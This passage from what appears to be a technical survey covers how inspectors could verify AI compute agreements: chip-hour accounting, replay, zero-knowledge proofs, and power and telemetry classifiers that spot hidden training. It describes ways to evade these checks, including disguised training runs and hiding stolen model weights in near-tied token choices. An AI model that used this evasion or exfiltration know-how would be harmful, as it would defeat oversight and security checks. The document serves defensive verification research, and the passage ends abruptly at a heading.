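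For inference, the third assumption now looks achievable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of a language model's outputs on four types of Nvidia chip, provided the inspector knows the settings that affect rounding. Training is harder. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to audit outsourced training, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed. Its method instead accepts numerical differences up to a small limit set by experiment, and a host could try to hide false work within that limit.

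### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting addresses work that left no record. The inspector calculates the total chip-hours available by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period. The inspector then uses random challenges to establish that the declared jobs are genuine, and replays a sample of them to measure how many chip-hours each kind of job needs. Next, the inspector subtracts the chip-hours the genuine jobs required and any when chips were demonstrably switched off or broken. The remainder is the most that hidden work could have used.

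The example site has 100,000 chips and a 30-day month has 720 hours, which makes 72 million chip-hours. If 1% is unaccounted for, the remainder is 720,000 chip-hours, the same as 1,000 chips running all month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they could perform

720,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a small training run by current standards. Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification company Lucid Computing, includes an appendix generated with an AI research tool that uses 10²⁷ FLOP as the reference for a frontier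 run. At 10²⁴ FLOP a month, a run of that size would take more than 80 years.

But 10²⁴ FLOP is still useful. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens. A host that already has a strong model could get more from it by training that model further. Lucid Computing assumes that a model at today's frontier uses about 400 billion of its weights for each token, and 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train such a model on about 400 billion more tokens. If the host could save its progress from month to month, it would pass the EU threshold in about ten months.

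The same 1% may matter more in future. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the size of training run, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which a policy stops working. A 1% tolerance is adequate for a rule against runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for a rule against runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

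The share of computation an inspector needs to account for also depends on how much computing power the host might have elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a target of more than 95%, because a state might have about 5% of its chips at secret sites. Reducing the unaccounted share at declared sites below 5% would then gain the inspector little. This reasoning suits an agreement to slow a whole country's AI development much better than a ban on training at one site, because 5% of the example site's capacity is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month.

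A busy chip may also have arithmetic capacity to spare. When a model writes an answer, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. In Lucid Computing's model of a 72-chip rack, writing answers at full speed takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 11% of the rack's peak. An inspector could therefore account for every chip-hour and still not know whether most of the arithmetic capacity was used. If the inspector counted operations instead, an honest inference site would look almost idle. The host might try to use the spare capacity for training, although inference already occupies much of the memory that training would need.

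Some researchers therefore want to account for memory as well. The protocols in *notes on software based compute usage verification* would require the host to keep the chip's memory full of agreed data and answer frequent questions about it. A host that had deleted the data to make room for other work would take too long to recalculate the answers. This could show that a chip is doing almost nothing, but it is much harder to show that it is doing one permitted computation and almost nothing else. The protocol sketched for that purpose needs a way to scramble a program so that the host can run it without understanding it, and the known methods would slow the work enormously. The note also warns that its analysis probably contains major errors, and suggests a simpler option for two rival states, which is to put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician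 set up each one together.

Accounting for how chips were used gets easier if part of the evidence shows what they could not have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes positive claims, that chips did a particular job, from negative claims, that they did not or could not do one. An example of a negative claim is that the connections between the chips were too slow for a large training run. Negative claims hold even if the host's declarations are incomplete or its software wastes operations.

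### Why a successful replay does not identify inference

Replay confirms that a given program turns a given input into a given output. For inference, the input is a question and the output is an answer. For a step of training, the input is a set of weights and some examples, and the output is a slightly different set of weights. Replay works equally well for both, so an accurate record of a forbidden training run will pass every challenge. The inspector therefore needs a way to tell what kind of program ran.

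An inspector could read the program on a computer that the inspector trusts. But the host may have written the code to be hard to understand, or may be using a training method unknown outside the company. Automating the inspection also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

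A perfect training detector cannot exist. Suppose one did. For any program A, one could write a second program that runs A, discards its results and then trains a model. The second program trains a model only if A eventually stops, so the detector's answer would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

The theorem still leaves several kinds of check possible. Inspectors can recognise a particular program, so an agreement can list approved inference programs and weights, and inspectors can compare their hashes with those of what ran. They can also use a cautious test that passes only programs it can confirm as inference, though some honest hosts with unusual software would then fail. The agreement could also require programs to be written in a restricted form, with a fixed number of steps and no open-ended loops. Such programs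 always stop, so the argument from Turing's result no longer applies. Inspectors can also measure a finished run, including how much data went in and how many operations it took.

An approved list is the simplest of these, but someone must examine each program before adding it, and hosts update their inference software often. Baker and colleagues would also require any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. This could expose a secretly trained model once the host used it widely, but not during training.

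A lack of trust is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. As with replay, an inspector's computer that reads the program could leak the host's secrets. If only the host's computer handles the program, the inspector has to judge the work by the size of its inputs and outputs and the amount of computing between them.

### Pieces of work too small for training

In 2026, Reuter and colleagues, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, proposed a test that uses only such outside measurements. The host first freezes a program and a set of weights by committing to their hashes. The site's traffic is compartmentalized if the host can divide it into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

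- each input is smaller than an agreed number of bytes;
- each output is smaller than an agreed number of bytes;
- the frozen program and weights can produce the output from that input alone, with no more than an agreed amount of computation.

Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training necessarily lacks it. They call their protocols for checking it "proofs of compartmentalization". Their main claim is that a data centre could not pass these protocols while running frontier training, even with a training algorithm designed to evade them. The inspector would not need to see confidential information, and the host could keep serving customers.

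The claim is plausible given the sizes involved. If the agreement allows requests of up to a million tokens, the length of several long books, the input limit is about 2.25 megabytes at 18 bits per token. Lucid Computing assumes a frontier model with 6 trillion weights, of which 400 billion are used per token. That model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to read each token, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens, ignoring the extra work that very long texts require.

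| Piece of work | Data it needs beyond the frozen files | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Longest permitted request | 2.25 megabytes | 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Whole training run on a trillion tokens | 2.25 terabytes, a million times the limit | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 million times the limit |
| One later training step on a million tokens | 48 to 96 terabytes, over 20 million times the limit | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times the limit |

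The last row covers the obvious way to cheat, which is to split the training run into small steps. A step on a third of a million tokens would stay within the limit on computation. But each step starts from weights that the previous steps have changed. Those weights are not in the frozen files, so they would have to arrive as input, together with the other numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Lucid Computing puts the total at 8 to 16 bytes per weight, which gives the terabytes in the table.

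The host could instead leave the changed weights in the chips' memory without declaring them. The site's outputs would then depend on something outside the frozen files and the declared input, so replay would fail to reproduce them. Or the host could rebuild the current weights at each step from all the training data used so far. Later steps would need almost as much data and computation as the whole run.

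Cleverer algorithms could narrow the gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that developers can compress gradients, the corrections calculated at each training step, by about 100 times with little harm. For 6 trillion weights at one byte each, a compressed gradient would still be about 60 gigabytes, more than 25,000 times the input limit. Dividing a model into thousands of small experts that train almost independently is a more serious possibility, because an expert of 5 megabytes would be only about twice the limit. The article reports no known example of a near-frontier model divided so finely, but also no strong reason why it could not be done. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Reuter and colleagues to cover algorithms designed for evasion. Whether such evasion would work depends on whether many tiny, nearly separate models can combine into a frontier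 one, which nobody has shown.

Some details of an agreement would matter as much as the limits themselves. New weights would need approval or a strict limit on how often they arrive. Otherwise, the host could train a little elsewhere, bring in the result as an "approved" update, and repeat this every hour. Random sampling alone cannot enforce the limits. Dividing the month's output into groups of about 150 tokens gives some 3.5 trillion records, and 3,200 random challenges would almost certainly miss a single record that concealed an enormous computation. The inspector can check the size of every input and output at the tap, but must rely on chip-hour accounting to show that no record took far more computation than declared.

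Compartmentalization also permits one use that helps training. An approved model can write millions of answers to train a different model at a secret site. Each answer is genuine inference and passes the test, and the site running the approved model trains nothing. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating and scoring attempts at a task, so a host could do that part openly if the frozen model were good enough.

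### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled outputs

To make a zero-knowledge proof that an output came from the frozen model, the host commits to the weights with a hash and expresses the computation as a large system of equations. It then produces a short proof that it knows values which satisfy all the equations and match the hash. The inspector can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights. But the equations have to describe the right program, and if the programmers leave out an equation, a host may be able to prove something false.

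The pass that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove involves about 5 × 10¹³ operations. One chip at the example site would finish them in 0.13 seconds, so the proof took about 6,000 times as long as the computation would on that chip. ZKML, an earlier system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. Both systems work with whole numbers to avoid reproducing the chip's exact rounding. Proofs that do reproduce it have taken over a million times as long as the original computation in tests on very small models.

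These figures explain why many researchers have set the method aside. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of training steps on models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, *OVIG* still described proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Cankaya treats proof systems as a "plan B" that could replace replay facilities once they mature.

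The estimates are much lower if the host proves only the outputs that the inspector picks at random. Suppose proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it. Proving 3,200 tokens then takes as much computing as producing 3.2 billion, which the example site does in 16 seconds. If the host set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion, or about 500,000 a month. By the sampling formula, the host could then expect to be caught after falsifying about a billion tokens, which could carry only about two gigabytes of data.

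This calculation may underestimate the computing needed, because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, and a proof may have to cover the processing of that text too. With an average of 10,000 tokens of earlier text, 3,200 proofs would take as much computing as the whole site performs in 44 hours, or about 6% of the month. That is far above the 1% that Cankaya would like verification to use, and half a million proofs would be infeasible.

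One way around this is to use the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier text so that it doesn't have to process the text again. If the host commits to hashes of these results as it produces them, a proof can take them as given and cover only the step that produced one new token. The inspector may later challenge the earlier steps in the same way. The computation needed for proofs falls back towards the first estimate, but each step now has a much larger output, since the intermediate results for one token can take up about 30 kilobytes, while the token itself takes two or three bytes. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes between racks inside the site. This is less than one copy of the training state in the table above, so it would not support ordinary training of a model that size, but it could matter for the highly compressed methods. Sampling thus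 makes the amount of computation manageable for inference if the host can commit to all those intermediate results with little extra computation, which nobody has shown at full scale.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend sampled proofs to declared training. In their design, the host commits in advance to the training procedure, the data and the initial weights. During the run, it hashes selected intermediate results, while taps record the traffic between machines. When the inspector challenges a step, the host reruns it on ordinary AI chips and supplies the results to the proof system, which checks randomly chosen numbers without repeating the whole step. If the system checks 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers in the step is below 10⁻²⁰. The proof's equations encode the chip's rounding rules, so the proof covers the calculation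 that actually took place. Each proof could also update a running total of the FLOP used, and would fail if the total passed a limit fixed at the start.

They estimate that the design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1's, mostly because the chips would have to give exactly repeatable results. They also estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the stage of training that works out how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, and that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

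The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token, all of which are common at the frontier. Like log sampling, it would cover only the runs that the host declares.

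## Experiments on recognising training from power and hardware signals

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs test work that the host has declared. To find an undeclared training run, an inspector can look for its physical effects, such as the power the chips draw, the memory they fill and the data they exchange.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

During inference, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer token by token, which leaves much of that capacity idle. Each training step starts with the same kind of processing as the prompt phase, called the forward pass. The backward pass, or backpropagation, follows with about twice as much arithmetic, and then an update changes the weights. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

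Chips that train one large model together pause about once a second to exchange corrections. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model each pause as a drop in power of about 30%. Because all the chips pause together, the building's power use dips at regular intervals. Inference software adds and removes customers' requests at every step, so its power use varies without a steady rhythm.

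Training differs from other work mostly in timing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training, so an inspector who looked only at that ratio would wrongly accuse many honest hosts.

### Who has to agree to each measurement

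The easiest data to get come from cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. To get these records, an inspector needs the cloud company's agreement or a law compelling disclosure, but no help from the customer renting the chips. Companies that own their chips keep no such records for an outsider.

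Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use. When the host runs its own chips, its software delivers the readings, so the host has to consent and could also forge them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026) proposes four ways to infer remotely how busy a chip is when the inspector can trust neither the host nor the chip, though the host still has to let the tests run.

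An inspector's own current probe bypasses the host's software, but someone has to open the server, clamp the probe around the power cables and make sure nobody interferes with it, which probably requires a permanent presence on site. A meter on the building's supply cable is much less intrusive. Electricity companies already meter that supply, although the method that Kimpson and colleagues propose needs at least two readings a second, far more than billing requires. Infrared images taken from outside need no consent, but they show only that a building is hot.

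### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres, in machines with up to eight chips. They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to AI (16 in one of their tables), such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The largest model had 70 billion weights in the training workloads and 671 billion in the inference workloads.

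The researchers read nine counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. Reading these does not measurably slow the work and reveals no code, data or weights. They then summarised each 30-second window as 166 numbers, including averages and measures of how regularly a signal repeats. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, classified each window as training or not.

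The forest classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. None of the test recordings were used to fit it, but some came from workloads that also appeared in the fitting data. When Rahman and Tajdari excluded an ordinary workload from that data entirely, accuracy averaged 97.6%. A forest fitted on eight types of chip scored at least 99.4% on the ninth, but one fitted on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

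Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised workloads over five rounds, inventing 20 families of disguise and improving the classifier after each round. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once trained on examples of a family, it detected all the disguised training in that family. A real host would use a disguise that the inspector had not seen, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the classifier's training and measures detection on that family. Detection then averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20. Detection was at least 99.6% for every disguise that spread training over several chips.

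The weakest case matters more than the average, because the host chooses the disguise. The detection rate fell below 90% for five families of disguise, and was 42.6% for the hardest. Watching for longer improves detection but also makes false alarms more likely. If windows were independent, ten of them would give the inspector a 99.6% chance of exposing the hardest disguise, but also a 27% chance of raising at least one false alarm on an honest server.

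Disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked evaded it up to 94% of the time before it was trained on examples of them. Rahman and Tajdari have published their classifier so that others can attack it. This helps research, but an inspector would need a private version that the host could not test disguises against.

All these figures depend on the counter readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say this requires signed messages, protected monitoring software and a reading path that the host cannot alter. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, such protections do not yet exist. The results are therefore most useful to a cloud company watching its customers, who control their own programs but not the machine underneath.

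Collecting more detailed data from the chip is much slower. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 counters from a tool that programmers use to find faults in their code. Rahman and Tajdari put the method's accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with those for recognising training, because *Wave* isn't designed to separate training from inference. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model doing inference is at least, or at most, as large as the host claims, and includes tests on three types of chip. Such a tool is too slow to run all the time, but an inspector could apply it to a random ten-thousandth of the work, which would add only about 0.5% to the total running time and provide information about the model that the lower-overhead counters cannot.

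### Measuring current from outside the chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) reports what an inspector could learn without trusting the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil that senses changes in current around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and of 25 non-AI workloads. They made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways.

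Their classifier also used random forests, one to decide whether the work was AI and another to decide whether it was training or inference. It reached 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Its errors went in both directions. Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, so expensive equipment was unnecessary.

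Gargiulo and Kulp then tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after seeing where the classifier struggled, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would catch a disguise that nobody has thought of. They also set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms in their own recordings, but it did cause some in recordings they had held back. The disguises reduced the host's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

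Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with the telemetry study's average accuracy on unseen disguises, which they give as 98.2%. The correct average is 92.2%, and 98.2% is the study's overall accuracy.

A bigger gap is that all their inference recordings show a model processing prompts, and none shows a model generating answers, which a site serving customers does all day. In November 2026, Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two versions of their classifier on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of genuine prompt processing as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the same windows, but it missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. This is a harsh test because Kimpson's equipment and models differed from the originals, but an inspector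 would face such differences at a real site.

Kimpson's own method learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of training. With 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model of 168 million weights, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day of tests, with a median delay of three seconds. However, the disguises had not been adapted to this detector. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training, and scientific computing set off the detector almost continuously.

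The method also depends on the quality of its reference recordings, which the inspector has to make on the host's own chips. When the recordings came from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector could at least notice those false alarms. In another test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, about 5% of the total. The monitor then entirely missed the hidden training run that was hardest to detect, and it raised no additional alarms that might have warned the inspector. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a host might hide.

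### From one chip to a whole site

Nobody has published measurements of this kind from a large training cluster. Rahman and Tajdari measured up to eight chips in one machine, and the two studies of electric current each used a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a larger site, using published measurements for training and their own model for inference.

Large runs are likely to be easier to spot. On a single A100 chip, the rhythm of training changes power use by only about 0.4%, because the chip doesn't have to wait for others. In a cluster, the chips pause at the same time, and their power use drops sharply. The rhythm of 10,000 synchronised chips is 10,000 times as strong as that of one chip, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about 100 times.

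In the simulation, a program tracked the repeating pattern in the readings as it sped up and slowed down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows from honest hosts. Only one of eight kinds of disguise could hide more than a quarter of the training windows. Its strongest form hid 73% of them, but the inspector still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment on real hardware, this form made the host use 93% more computing to train an equally good model. It is unknown whether a frontier training run would need the same proportion of extra computing.

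The program detects a rhythm in the power signal, which other machinery can also produce. For example, the A100's power management oscillates a little slower than once every two seconds. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to help the electricity grid can weaken the rhythm, and the inspector would then need a meter closer to the chips. The simulated runs also took up at least a fifth of the site's AI load, whereas the hidden run at the example site uses a tenth of the chips.

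A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. In tests on A100 chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that total energy alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some number formats faster than others.) With the fullest access, which included replay of the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month at the example site.

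### What false alarms mean over a month

In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several such rates now exist, but they look very different when an inspector has to rely on them.

The example site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each. A 30-day month contains 86,400 windows of 30 seconds, so the inspector would judge about a billion windows across the site. If the host were honest throughout, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce 33 million alarms, or 88 a day from every server. A team that could investigate 100 alarms a month would need a rate of about one in ten million.

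| Method | False alarms in tests | Same rate for a month at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% of 30-second windows | 33 million |
| Current probe, idle chip (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) | 1 in 8.35 hours | 8.6 million |
| Current probe, chip writing answers (same study) | None in 0.475 hours, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour | Anywhere from none to 450 million |
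| Simulated site meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 3 in 2,000 days | 0.05, or one in about two years |

The third row shows that a short test can establish little about the rate of false alarms. To be 95% confident that a chip causes no more than one false alarm a month, an experimenter would have to record about three months of honest work without one. Even at that rate, 100,000 chips could produce 100,000 false alarms a month.

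The site meter does so well because it makes one decision about the whole building, using a full day of evidence. An inspector could also combine evidence from the chip counters over time, acting only when ten windows in a row looked like training. If errors were independent, this would almost never happen on a server that was not training. But classifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same work. If 3% of the servers, or about 380, ran a program that always resembled training, they would stay flagged all month, and waiting for more windows would not clear them.

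Counting flagged servers can still reveal a large run. If the host were honest, about 380 servers would be flagged at any moment. If the host trained a model on 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, the count would rise to nearly 1,600, or to about 880 under the most effective disguise in the telemetry study. The inspector would have to know the normal count well, since a surge in prompt-reading might raise it just as much. A run on a dozen servers would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and about 97% of the flagged servers would have been flagged wrongly.

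For these reasons, an alarm is better used to decide where to replay work than as evidence of a violation. The inspector can also raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but will then miss more training.

### Are training and inference growing alike?

All these methods assume that training looks different from inference. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model generates many attempts at each task during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, reports that generating the attempts takes most of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that used up to 1,920 chips to train the model and up to 8,576 to generate text. If one job used both maximums, 82% of its chips were doing inference.

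The four studies that tried to recognise training do not list reinforcement learning among their workloads, so their accuracy figures do not cover it. Their results still suggest that a good classifier would label the 8,576 chips as inference, which is what they were doing, and the other 1,920 as training. That would expose a breach if the host had promised to do no training at the site. But an inspector who counted only the training chips would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of more than five. And if the host kept the training chips at a secret site, inspectors would see only inference at the declared one. Compartment limits also leave this gap open.

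Generating text for training differs from serving customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that customers' requests arrive unpredictably and go to a model that rarely changes. In reinforcement learning, the host typically launches a known batch of tasks, waits for the whole batch to finish, and keeps replacing the model with a newer version. A network tap might detect the regular arrival of new weights, and a power meter might detect the batches. The existing classifiers were not built to look for these signals, but testing for them would be a reasonable next experiment.

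Inference is also becoming more like training, which would cause more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers that only read prompts or process large batches offline may have a training-like rhythm. One classifier flagged all of Kimpson's honest prompt-reading, which suggests that the problem is real.

Only training still involves a backward pass and an update, and the experiments show that instruments can usually detect both on the chips where they happen. A rule about training may still miss much of what makes a model capable, because some capability comes from extra work after training, which even a perfect classifier would correctly label as inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the finished model can make many attempts at each problem or reason for longer.

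## Experiments on replay, memory wiping and bandwidth limits

An inspector who cannot reliably recognise training can still make it hard to do in secret. Replay limits what the host can send out disguised as declared inference. Memory wipes delete the data a hidden job has accumulated, and bandwidth limits stop racks of chips from exchanging the large updates that training usually needs. Engineers have tested parts of all three, mostly on one or two servers.

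### Why a rerun can differ from the original

Replays can give different results because a chip rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip may add thousands of numbers to get one result. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and other customers' requests can affect which ones.

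The differences are tiny, but they can change a model's answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a model with 235 billion weights the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers.

In normal use, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which any computer can regenerate the same series. An inspector who knows the seed can repeat the choice. But if the two best totals are 7.312 and 7.311, a rounding difference may reverse their order, and the inspector then gets a different token than the host did, even though the host is honest.

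A dishonest host could run a model that needs less compute than the one it declared and blame rounding for the differences in output. It could also hide data in the mismatches allowed in replay. Whenever the top two tokens are nearly tied, it could choose the first to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1.

### Tests of replay

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how large each mismatch is. The inspector feeds the host's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. The score is zero if the host's token matches, and otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' totals. Rounding can cause a small gap but rarely a large one. The inspector averages the scores over many tokens.

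Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. Five configurations were honest and differed only in the chips, how the work was spread across them, or the software. The other four each broke the declaration in one way, by using weights compressed to four bits, storing intermediate results less precisely, making the model's choices slightly more random, or using the wrong seed.

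In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The check separated the compressed model from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Less precise storage of intermediate results was harder to spot, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models.

The 30-billion-weight model, a mixture of experts, was harder to check. One honest configuration, which used different inference software, differed from the reference about as much as a dishonest one did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results. Even without it, the average score could not reliably detect the slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from several types of chip. The score could detect the increase within a few thousand tokens when the inspector used the same chips and software as the host. A replay facility therefore needs to match the host's equipment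 closely or use a formula that gives more weight to rare large gaps, which also helped in these tests.

The check adds almost no work for the host, because ordinary inference software already lets users set the seed. The inspector can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the host generated it, since the model can read all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to identify the compressed model this way, but the host has to record and send the fingerprints. The fingerprints also can't show that the model chose the text, since a host could write any text and calculate matching fingerprints afterwards.

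Most of these tests simulated a host that cuts corners or makes mistakes. In the only test of deliberate disguise, the researchers adjusted the randomness of a degraded model until its tokens looked as likely, on average, as the declared model's. This defeated a simpler check that ignores the seed, but not DiFR.

### Hiding data in near-ties

A host that wants to smuggle out data is harder to guard against. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that replay could limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the same 30-billion-weight model's output could otherwise carry. If a site sent out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

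*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested attacks on this kind of check using four models with up to 32 billion weights. On replay, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers failed to match, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch, so an inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would repeatedly accuse an honest host.

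Their monitor instead keeps a running total of evidence, starting at 1. The total can rise after an answer with a suspiciously wide mismatch and fall after an answer without one, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the model, equipment and mix of questions are the same as when the inspector measured the host's honest error rate. Signal classifiers that judge each short window separately have no such protection against accumulating false alarms.

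When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated sequences of answers for every model, usually after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms on honest traffic. For comparison, the researchers turned the rule from Rinberg and colleagues into an immediate alarm, which flagged every honest sequence and missed this attack every time.

An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to the closest ties, where honest mismatches are common. On one model with 32 billion weights, the monitor still detected every sequence carrying 0.026 hidden bits per token, typically after 85 answers, but only 5.6% of those carrying 0.010. On the mixture of experts with 30 billion weights, it detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, or about one hidden bit every 33 tokens.

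Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues considered a hacker who had broken into a company's server. In an inspection, the host runs the software and knows the seed, so the stronger attack is the relevant one. At the example site, which produces 2 × 10⁸ tokens per second, 0.030 bits per token would be about 6 megabits per second, or 66 gigabytes a day. An inspector who collected many more than 250 answers might catch some of these attacks, but not one by a host whose mismatches followed exactly the same pattern as honest ones.

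### Making results exactly repeatable

A host can remove variation in rounding, rather than log every setting that affects it, by using software that makes chips add numbers in the same order however many requests they are handling. On identical hardware, the inspector then only needs to check that the tokens are equal.

Two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, now train models with such software. DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%. At the example site, a 5% slowdown would be like losing 5,000 chips.

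For training, the host may have to share more. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which the company training the model gives the auditor a log of how it rounded numbers, its random choices and the model's design. The auditor uses these to repeat the training and look for the point where the two runs diverge.

### Proving that memory is empty

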